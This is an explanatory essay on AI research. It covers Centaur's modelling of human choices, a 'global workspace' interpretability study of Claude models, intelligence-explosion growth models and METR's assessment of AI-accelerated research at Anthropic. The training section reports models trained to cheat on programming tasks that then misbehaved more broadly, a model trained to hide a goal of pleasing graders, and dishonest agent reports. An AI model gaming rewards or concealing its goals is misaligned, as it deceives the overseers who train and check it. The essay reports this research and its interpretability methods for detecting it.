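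Clever people disagree about ethics and some do terrible things, but this does not settle the matter, because a moral realist can say that they were not clever enough. Even if all four premises were true, the correct values might not favour people, since they could require great sacrifices for other beings. The argument is a poor reason to stop worrying about a machine's goals, because it fails if any premise is false, and people might learn which one only after building the machine.

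### A model that predicts human choices

Centaur is a language model trained to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by further training an existing language model on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out in words. More than 60,000 participants made over ten million choices in these experiments. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, reports that the model predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. It also predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data, and generalised to changed cover stories and new kinds of task.

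Binz and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal activity resembled the brain's. They used it to predict activity in the language regions of five people who had each read 1,000 short sentences in a brain scanner. The model's middle layers gave the best predictions. The extra training on human choices made the model only slightly more brain-like by this measure. The correlation between predicted and measured activity rose by an average of 0.007, and the increase was not statistically significant for any single layer.

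According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Binz and colleagues treat the match between Centaur's behaviour and people's as a sign that the model and the human mind are alike at a deeper level. Critics dispute that inference. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, and a suitable prompt could make it give reaction times of one millisecond.

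*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. Centaur does not specify a mechanism for human thought, and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that did not come from people. Other researchers removed the task instructions from some experiments or replaced them with misleading ones, and Centaur still predicted the answers better than the cognitive models. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in the sequence of choices rather than on understanding the task.

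Musslick (2025) points out that a good simulator does not need the right mechanism. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. But a simulator of people should reproduce known findings and carry over to new experiments, and Musslick judges that Centaur is not yet reliable enough. As the 256 digits show, training made the model human-like where there were human data to copy, but its machine abilities appeared elsewhere. A superintelligence would spend much of its time on problems that no person has solved, where there would be no human behaviour to copy.

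### A workspace inside language models

The best recent evidence that machines and people have similar internal workings comes from the study by Gurnee and colleagues, which Anthropic announced in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. They drew on global workspace theory, an account of how the brain makes information conscious. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in the brain without our awareness. A small selection of information enters a shared workspace, where all these processes can use it and the person can put it into words. The researchers asked whether Anthropic's Claude models had developed anything similar, working mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

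A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes its output in a series of layers. To find out what a model is ready to say at a middle layer, the researchers invented a tool called the Jacobian lens:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

- $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity at layer $\ell$ and token $t$.
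- $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its activity at the last layer, at the same token or a later one.
- The fraction is the amount by which a small change in the first would change the second.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over token positions and a thousand sample texts.
- $J_\ell$ is the resulting table of numbers for layer $\ell$.

Multiplying the model's current activity by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into vocabulary gives a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, the list reflects what the model tends to say in that state, whether or not it does so this time. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that a few of these word-directions can account for. This part made up at most a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer.

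They then tested the effect of changing the J-space's contents. When they asked the model to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the list just before the answer. After they swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representation of each concept into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part brought the new answer into the model's top five on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder, even though the remainder held about 93 per cent of the variation.

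The J-space also carried silent reasoning. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the list, although the model wrote neither. Routine processing mostly bypassed the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there as the model read a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue it.

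In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop workspace theory, regard the result as a landmark. They suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thinking, on which brains and machines converge. They are not neutral, since the result supports their theory and Anthropic invited their comments (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). But they also proposed tests that could have counted against the idea. In one, the model read a passage that implied France without naming it and had to name a different country. Removing the concept from the early part of the workspace made the model name the implied country by mistake about five times as often, but it could still name that country when asked to.

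Both groups list differences between this workspace and the human one.

| Feature | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Sustaining a thought | Feedback loops in the brain keep it active | Activity passes once through a fixed number of layers; to continue, the model has to write tokens and read them back |
| Access to the recent past | Working memory fades within seconds | The model can retrieve its internal states from earlier in the text |
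| Capacity | Three or four items | About 25 word-concepts, which may amount to about six distinct ideas |
| Format | Words, images, intended movements | Mostly words, as far as the lens can detect |
| Body and lasting memory | Both | No body; a conversation leaves the model's connections unchanged |
| Sense of self | Rarely separate from awareness | The workspace exists before training gives the model the Assistant's point of view |

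Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average of many such tables need not resemble any one of them. They prove that the lens ranks each direction in the model's activity by the product of three quantities: how strongly a small push in that direction affects the output, how steady the effect is from one token to the next, and how similar it is across contexts. A direction can score highly on all three whether it accounts for very little of the model's activity or a great deal. The small size of the J-space is therefore weaker evidence of a limited workspace than it seems.

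Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the J-space is a workspace. Their analysis does not undermine the swapping experiments, because those changed the model's answers directly. There is still a real but partial likeness in how people and language models use information, but it does not show that the models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work does not show that they lack experiences either.

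### How training changes what models pursue

A model can have a human-like workspace before it has anything like a point of view. Gurnee and colleagues gave two versions of a model a message from a user who said their pain had gone after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. In the version that had finished its training as the Assistant, "unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the message. In the earlier version, the words at the same point were "pain", "now" and "feels". So the later training seems to produce the concern for the user, and different training could produce something else.

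MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real programming exercises using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model learned to cheat on many of the exercises and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. Safety training then restored good behaviour in conversation, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model worked on longer programming tasks. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that training can instil more than its designers intended.

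Gurnee and colleagues used their lens to examine the same models on 40 ordinary programming requests. One request was for a program to check credit-card numbers, with no test to cheat on. As the badly trained models began to answer, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were common in their J-space, but these words were almost absent from a normal model's. The words appeared after training on the documents alone, and reinforcement learning then strengthened them.

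Marks and colleagues trained a model to please the automatic graders used in AI training, which it believed had odd preferences such as chocolate in recipes, and to hide this aim from users. Few people would recognise this goal as their own, but researchers could still read signs of it in ordinary words. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the model's J-space even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Similarities in how models and people work can thus help people detect goals that differ from their own.

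Training can also improve what a model pursues. Gurnee and colleagues added a question asking for reflection to unfinished tasks, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer it using ethical principles. They did not train its behaviour in the tasks. They then had it write reports in situations where an AI agent had invented a software bug, and scored dishonesty from 0 to 1. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing the ethics-related directions from the J-space raised it to 0.22. On a second test, in which the model's instructions told it to mislead users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and the same kind of removal raised it only to 0.23.

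This experiment bears on the moral realist's argument. The untrained model wrote the reflections itself after the researchers showed it the principles, so it could already state the right values and apply them to a case. But it did not act on them nearly as consistently until it was trained further. A model of this size cannot show what a superintelligence would do with moral knowledge, but the result does show that present systems can know a value without reliably acting on it.

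All these results come from models that researchers altered on purpose, and Anthropic did much of the work on its own systems. The results show that training can make a model's goals better or worse, but not how often ordinary training produces bad goals.

### Would the likeness last?

Today's models get much of their resemblance to people from human writing, but reinforcement learning depends less on that writing. A system rewarded for working programs or correct proofs doesn't have to reach them as a person would. How much of the resemblance survives such training probably depends on what produced it.

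A shared workspace seems fairly durable because it appears to be useful. Gurnee and colleagues found one in a model that had only learned to predict text, and it remained after later training. The part that people can read may be less durable. The researchers warn that well-practised computations bypass the J-space, so heavy reinforcement could turn a bad habit into a routine that the lens would miss. They also suspect that the workspace is made of words because the models take in and produce words. If so, a machine that mostly exchanged raw signals with other machines might have a workspace that no person could read.

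Fewer pressures keep a machine's behaviour and goals human-like. Centaur's memory was already unlike ours in a test outside its training data, and MacDiarmid and colleagues changed a model's conduct well beyond the tasks they trained it on. Developers can counteract such changes, as the reflection experiment did, but they have to keep doing so as the rewards for other things grow.

Much then depends on how AI systems build their successors. If they continue to train new models on human writing and on the output of earlier models, some likeness will pass down, perhaps in diluted form. If they find a better method that uses no human data, human text will no longer be a reason for likeness. The only likeness left would be what all capable minds share because they model the same world and need similar means to their ends. By Bostrom's account, those means include resources that people need too.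 Goal-content integrity would give an AI that designs its successor a reason to pass on its own goals, but this does not guarantee that the goals people first gave it would persist. Gurnee and colleagues and Binz and colleagues studied models that people had built and had trained largely on human writing, so the likeness they found is weak evidence about machines several generations removed from human builders and human text.

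## Could AI that builds AI set off an intelligence explosion?

The faster each generation of AI can produce the next, the sooner machines might be several generations removed from their human builders. AI systems already help with this work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) mentions systems that have found a faster way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code of new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. People dispute whether this help builds on itself. If every improvement makes the next one arrive sooner, capabilities grow at an ever faster rate. But if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, progress surges and then slows.

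*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that AI can keep speeding up without more human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In the broader and more common sense, an intelligence explosion requires only this acceleration. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks recent models confuse self-sustaining acceleration with infinite growth, and so make infinite growth look easier to reach than it is.

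### The growth equation

Ord starts from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central equation gives the speed at which technology improves:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

- $A$ is the level of technology. For AI, it usually means the efficiency of the software, or how much work a given amount of computing power can do.
- $dA/dt$ is the speed at which $A$ rises.
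- $L$ is the amount of research labour.
- $\lambda$ (at most 1) allows for duplicated effort. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work.
- $\beta$ (above 0) allows for ideas getting harder to find. The higher it is, the more labour each further percentage gain requires.
- $\delta$ is the productivity of a researcher.

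If the number of researchers is fixed, technology in this model grows more slowly than exponentially, because each percentage gain takes longer than the last. Jones explained the steady growth of the past by noting that better technology had also let the population grow, and with it the number of researchers.

AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their operators have a fixed amount of computing power, $C$. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then $L = CA$, and putting this into the equation gives

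$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = kA^{r}, \qquad r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

where $k$ stands for the constants $\delta C^{\lambda}$. The exponent $r$ is above 1 exactly when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, which means that the extra researchers add more than the growing difficulty of the research takes away. If $r$ is 1, growth is exponential. If $r$ is below 1, growth is slower than that. If $r$ is above 1, $A$ follows a hyperbola and goes to infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

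Small differences in $r$ matter a great deal. If $A$ starts at 1 and $k$ is 1 per year, the solution is $A(t) = [1 + (1-r)t]^{1/(1-r)}$, or $e^t$ when $r$ is 1.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 30 | 134 | about 310 million |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, an observer with rough measurements could hardly tell the three cases apart. The date of the singularity also depends heavily on $r$. With these starting values, it comes after $1/(r-1)$ years, so lowering $r$ from 1.2 to 1.1 delays it from year five to year ten and reduces $A$ at year four to only about 165.

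Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Exponential growth is a good model of a young animal population, even though crowding eventually stops it. A hyperbola could likewise describe AI progress well over a very large range of capabilities before it stopped fitting. Some factor left out of the model would have to limit growth before it reached the infinite value.

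### A different quantity with the same name

The letter $r$ has another meaning in much of the literature. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers whether better software could cause an explosion while computer hardware stays the same. Their $r$ is the number of times AI software doubles in capacity each time cumulative research effort on it doubles. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a formula in which this $r$ equals $\lambda/\beta$ when research needs only labour.

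Ord's exponent and this ratio both equal 1 when $\lambda$ equals $\beta$ and exceed 1 when $\lambda$ is larger, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. Their values otherwise differ. With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.4, Ord's $r$ is 1.2 and Eth and Davidson's is 1.5. If $\beta$ is 0.2 instead, the figures are 1.4 and 3. Someone who put the 3 into Ord's equation would predict a far faster explosion than the model implies.

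Eth and Davidson show how the ratio works with an imaginary laboratory that has one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, and the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the researchers need 2 papers, then 6, then 18. Their number doubles each time, so the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and the number of doublings becomes infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases. The threshold between slowing and accelerating progress is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

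Software progress could be fast at first even if each doubling took longer than the last. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and Eth and Davidson's $r$ is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They roughly estimate that the leading systems were improving by a similar amount each year when they wrote, including gains from better hardware and higher spending. But the systems improving after full automation could already do all AI research. With an $r$ of 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

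### Growth that comes in steps

The growth equation assumes that every tiny improvement helps with research at once, but real AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute anything. Each step takes one generation time.

If $r = 1.2$ again but the gains feed back only once a year, $A$ goes from 1 to 2, 4.3, 10, 26 and 76 over five years. In the continuous model, it reaches infinity at year five. The yearly growth rate still rises, from 100 per cent in the first year to 192 per cent in the fifth, so growth is faster than exponential. But there is no singularity, however long the growth continues, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

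Ord proves that when progress comes in steps there is a singularity if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. He names this the Zeno condition.
2. The gains add up to more than any finite amount. He names this the boundlessness condition.

Generation times of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on meet the Zeno condition because they add up to one year. Generation times of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but they fail the condition because they shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit.

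Whether an AI reaches a singularity, meaning infinite ability in finite time, depends almost entirely on how quickly the self-improvement loop shortens. If it shortens too slowly, gains of any size won't be enough. Ord imagines a system that multiplies its ability by $2^A$ on every turn of the loop, while the turns take 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on. It grows extremely fast but never reaches a singularity. He compares it with a system that does reach one, even though it adds only 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on to its ability, because its turns shorten very slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$.

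Even in continuous models, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. If $dA/dt$ is $A\log A$, then $A$ grows as an exponential of an exponential, which overtakes every ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord thinks this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose. In continuous models, this happens only in a narrow range of cases. But if progress comes in steps, he argues, we should expect such growth whenever returns are high and generation times cannot fall all the way to zero.

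### Solomonoff's doublings

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple model of such a loop in 1985. Human engineers had been doubling computing speed regularly for decades. Suppose AI takes over their work and runs on the computers it improves. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, because the AI engineers now think twice as fast. Each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years.

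Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because someone has to build and install the new machines.

| Doubling | Speed reached | Finished with no minimum | Finished with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | month 24 | month 24 |
| 2nd | 4 times | month 36 | month 36 |
| 3rd | 8 times | month 42 | month 42 |
| 4th | 16 times | month 45 | month 45 |
| 5th | 32 times | month 46.5 | month 46.5 |
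| 6th | 64 times | month 47.25 | month 47.5 |
| 7th | 128 times | month 47.6 | month 48.5 |
| 18th | 262,144 times | moments before month 48 | month 59.5 |

The minimum makes no difference for almost four years. After that, it prevents the singularity, and growth becomes exponential, with speed doubling every month. Speed still increases 4,096-fold each year, through twelve doublings that would have taken 24 years at the old pace of one every two years. Without the minimum, the eighteenth doubling would have to take about eight minutes, which nobody could achieve with physical chips.

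The growth is exponential after month 46.5 only because each step brings the same proportional gain. Growth would become linear if each step added a fixed amount, and would stay faster than exponential if the proportional gain rose with each step.

Generation times vary with the kind of improvement. Ord puts them at decades for designing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips, months for better pretraining (the long first stage of training a model), and seconds for better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps). But a model that only rewrites its own scaffolding soon runs out of useful changes, even if each takes seconds, because the model itself stays the same. Ord expects that AI could shorten all these times considerably, but that there is a limit to how short each can get.

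He therefore finds it quite plausible that AI will first improve exponentially at the speed of human research, and that the growth rate will then climb as AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. Once generation times can fall no further, growth would be exponential again, but at machine speed. It would finally level off as the systems approach some limit. Models with a singularity might fit the period of falling generation times well and fail soon afterwards.

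### How long could high returns last?

Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, citing the critic Thorstad, whose *Against the singularity hypothesis* also disputes Chalmers's proportionality thesis. The assumption is strong because $r$ has to stay above 1 while the technology changes beyond recognition. In the example with $r$ at 1.2, $A$ rises more than 3,000-fold in four years. Even a perfect measurement of the exponent over the first tenfold gain would give researchers little reason to think that it still held after two more tenfold gains. Genewein and colleagues add that growth rates in finite natural systems usually fall long before any singularity, which gives an S-shaped curve.

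Eth and Davidson accept that returns must eventually fall to zero on fixed hardware, but they argue that the limit is probably far above the first systems able to automate AI research. Humans are unlikely to be the most intelligent beings possible, since they were simply the first on Earth intelligent enough to do science. People also learn with much less computation than AI systems do. Eth and Davidson estimate that a brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations from birth to productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly a hundred times as many. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, but they suggest that software could improve a lot.

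Even if the limit is distant, the acceleration could be short, because returns could fall gradually all the way there. Davidson and Houlden model this by lowering their $r$ by the same amount each time software doubles, so that it reaches zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating once $r$ falls to 1. From their median starting value of 1.2, that takes a sixth of the doublings between the start and the limit. They guess that the limit lies 6 to 16 powers of ten above the first fully automated research systems. At the median starting value, the acceleration would then end after software had improved by a factor of between 10 and about 460. Progress would continue, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

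Their simulations vary all these numbers, as well as the initial speed-up from full automation, which has a median of eightfold. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not trust the exact figures. But it does show that the initial speed-up alone could account for much of a fast transition, so diminishing returns, though a very good reason to reject a singularity, are a much weaker reason to expect a slow transition.

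### Scarce computers and slow experiments

In the growth equation, computing power is constant and all progress comes from thought. But researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use a lot of computing power. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the outcome depends on whether labour and computing power are what economists call gross complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. A bakery with one oven does not bake much more bread when it hires a hundred more bakers. If AI research is like that, the loop fizzles out however many AI researchers there are.

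Davidson and Houlden choose an intermediate assumption. Leaving out constants, their research input is

$$R = L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of labour, and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. Their $r$ then becomes $\lambda\alpha/\beta$. With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.4, it is 1.5 if labour is all that matters. If labour and experiments have equal weight, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $r$ drops to 0.75. The same laboratory would go from acceleration to a fizzle, although nothing had changed about duplicated effort or the supply of ideas.

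In this formula, enough extra labour can still make up for any shortage of computers. If labour and computers are gross complements, it cannot, and research input eventually stops rising. The growth equation then reduces to $dA/dt \propto A^{1-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.4, software in the long run improves in proportion to $t^{2.5}$, where $t$ is time, so it would keep getting better but at a falling percentage rate.

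Eth and Davidson offer several replies:

- More efficient software makes each experiment cheaper, so the same computers can run more of them.
- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power.
- A large supply of AI researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, choose the most informative experiments and stop them as soon as the result is clear.
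- Research could shift towards scaffolding, prompting and other methods that need few large experiments.

The reply that experiments will need less computing power is the most important of these, because it implies that effective computing power grows as the software improves. It works only if experiments can stay the same size. Eth and Davidson note that once the best systems are far more advanced, researchers may learn very little about them from experiments on something like GPT-3. If useful experiments have to grow as fast as the leading models do, efficiency gains will not free up any computing power.

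Past progress cannot easily settle this, because software improved while computing power was also growing rapidly. An estimate that credits human researchers with all of that improvement would overstate the returns to their labour.

Training also takes time, even for a company with plenty of computers. If a training run lasts months, each new generation of AI takes at least that long, unless better algorithms shorten the run. Davidson and Houlden test a version of their model in which some of the software gains go into faster training instead of better systems, and their broad conclusion stays the same. Ord also expects training times to fall, but only to a minimum that no further software improvement can reduce. Both views can be right, because a minimum time per generation rules out a singularity but still allows several years' worth of progress in a single year.

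### Efficiency and intelligence

Ord points out that $A$ in the standard model measures efficiency, so when it doubles, the same computers run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. He calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion.

In this respect, the model would give a lower bound on what the loop could do, because AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more than making them cheaper to run. Eth and Davidson try to account for such gains by counting any gain in ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's research output as doubling efficiency would. This makes the calculation possible, but it assumes that a better idea is equivalent to some number of extra workers.

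The model may also overestimate how capable AI would become. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord suggests that performance may level off on tasks without such a check. If so, a system with unlimited efficiency could solve every checkable problem and still not be superintelligent, because superintelligence requires surpassing people across the board.

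It is also unclear which scale to use for intelligence. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly, but a rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. Ord shows that a singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

Some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. A system that fails once in 100 tasks completes 100 tasks per failure. If it fails once in 1,000, the figure is 1,000, and if it never fails, the figure is infinite, although its success rate has only gone from 99 to 100 per cent. The research organisation METR publishes a time horizon, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Ord thinks this measure behaves somewhat like tasks per failure. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability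 on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be unable to keep learning or have original ideas.

### What researchers would have to measure

A rising growth rate does not prove that a singularity is coming. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, ability would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether a singularity is coming without a strong assumption about the shape of the curve, because growth could later speed up or slow down.

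Researchers could still find out much more about how long and how fast the loop might accelerate. They would need to know at least the following:

- How much faster research goes when AI labour increases and computing power does not. This would show how far labour can replace experiments.
- How much harder each further improvement is to find, and whether the difficulty is itself rising. A single average over the past decade would hide such a change.
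- How long each important loop takes, and how short it could become. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.
- How much one gain in a model's capabilities adds to those of its successor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats this "core feedback loop" as the quantity on which the degree of acceleration depends.
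- Which parts of each loop still wait for people.

AI companies could measure the first of these directly by giving several research teams the same computing power but different numbers of AI researchers. Public data cannot replace this experiment, because labour and computing power have grown together.

Estimates of $r$ would still be imprecise. Davidson and Houlden allow for values from 0.4 to 3.6, a range that includes both progress that soon slows and progress that accelerates sharply. Near the threshold between the two, an error too small for any current test to detect could reverse the long-run prediction. Direct evidence about generation times may be more useful, because companies can time a training run far more accurately than anyone can measure intelligence.

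### Where people are the slow step

The substitution $L = CA$ assumes that research needs no human labour. Until AI can do every part of the research, people will limit how fast it goes. Suppose one research cycle takes 100 days, and five of those days are work that only people can do. Even if AI made everything else instantaneous, the cycle would still take five days, so research could go at most 20 times as fast. Eth and Davidson point out that researchers could concentrate on the remaining work. If AI automated 95 per cent of tasks, the other 5 per cent could get 20 times as much human effort as before. More people would speed up tasks that they can divide, but not a decision that one person has to think through.

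People might also choose to stay involved. Davidson and Houlden assume that no one pauses to understand new developments, check that a system is safe or assess the legal risks. A company could keep such pauses even when its AI no longer needed human help, and the pauses would then set the minimum generation time. In Solomonoff's model, a six-month human review after every doubling would eventually limit growth in speed to about fourfold a year, however fast the AI engineers worked. A three-month review would limit it to 16-fold, and a one-month review to 4,096-fold. Before AI took over, speed rose only about 1.4-fold a year.

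These figures hold only if each generation brings one doubling. AI researchers could keep working during the review and prepare a much larger improvement for the next release. Ord warns that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Controlling only the timing of releases could therefore make each one more dangerous, so the review would also have to limit the size of the jumps.

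The reviewers could run short of time even without an explosion. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would arrive every year. People would have a tenth of the time to notice each problem and respond to it.

Human reactions could also keep AI progress close to exponential, even though exponential growth requires $r$ to be exactly 1, which seems very unlikely to happen by chance. Eth and Davidson compare AI progress with the Covid pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as infections rose and dropped them as infections fell. In many countries, this kept each case leading to about one new case for long periods. If people similarly slowed AI research whenever it seemed too fast and removed the barriers whenever it seemed too slow, $r$ might stay close to 1.

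## Is AI already speeding up its own development, and how much do people still direct?

Most of the figures that would show whether AI is speeding up its own development are private, because AI companies do most of the research themselves. In 2026 Anthropic opened some of its records to METR, the non-profit organisation that publishes the time horizon. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and published their assessment on 5 November.

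uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists what Anthropic shared. It included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the amount of computing power that went into each, test scores of unreleased models, the company's own analyses of how much AI helps, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed the staff responsible. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them.

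### Two years of progress in one

METR's central estimate is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its researchers found any marked acceleration surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on computing power, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. Most of the staff on the project came to think the estimate was probably right, but they still disagreed with one another.

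The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, reports METR's finding that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic's models gain about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

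Ord has objected that part of this gain may be a single jump. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he notes that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off rise in ability. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rises by 19 in a year, apparently 1.9 times as fast. If 5 of those 19 points came from a jump that will not recur, the lasting rate is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord's own estimate, after allowing for Mythos, is also 1.4.

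Scores from later models help to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change, because after a one-time jump the index would go back to rising at its old rate. Anthropic finished training three newer, unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its technical document for another model, Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Ord and METR both estimate an acceleration but disagree about its size, which Ord puts at 1.4 times.

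METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, other sets of tests and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a result of around two. The speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with those of other companies instead of with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, its faster progress is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, since a company that is behind can copy methods others have already found. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced after checking the comparison using public data.

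The 1.9 figure also depends on the baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. If the normal rate was a quarter higher than the one METR used, the figure would fall to about 1.5.

A more basic limitation is that the AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Nobody knows whether AI has improved as quickly at messier work, such as deciding which of several unclear problems deserves attention. The index may also miss real gains. METR notes that scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

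### What is driving it

METR, which had Anthropic's figures for the computing power used in each area of training, is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs use more computing power each year, but compute was already growing before October 2025 and contributed to the earlier, slower rate of progress. It could explain the faster rate only if it had started growing faster than before.

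This conclusion does not fully resolve Ord's objection, because a single unusually large run can raise the scores even when computing power grows no faster over the whole period.

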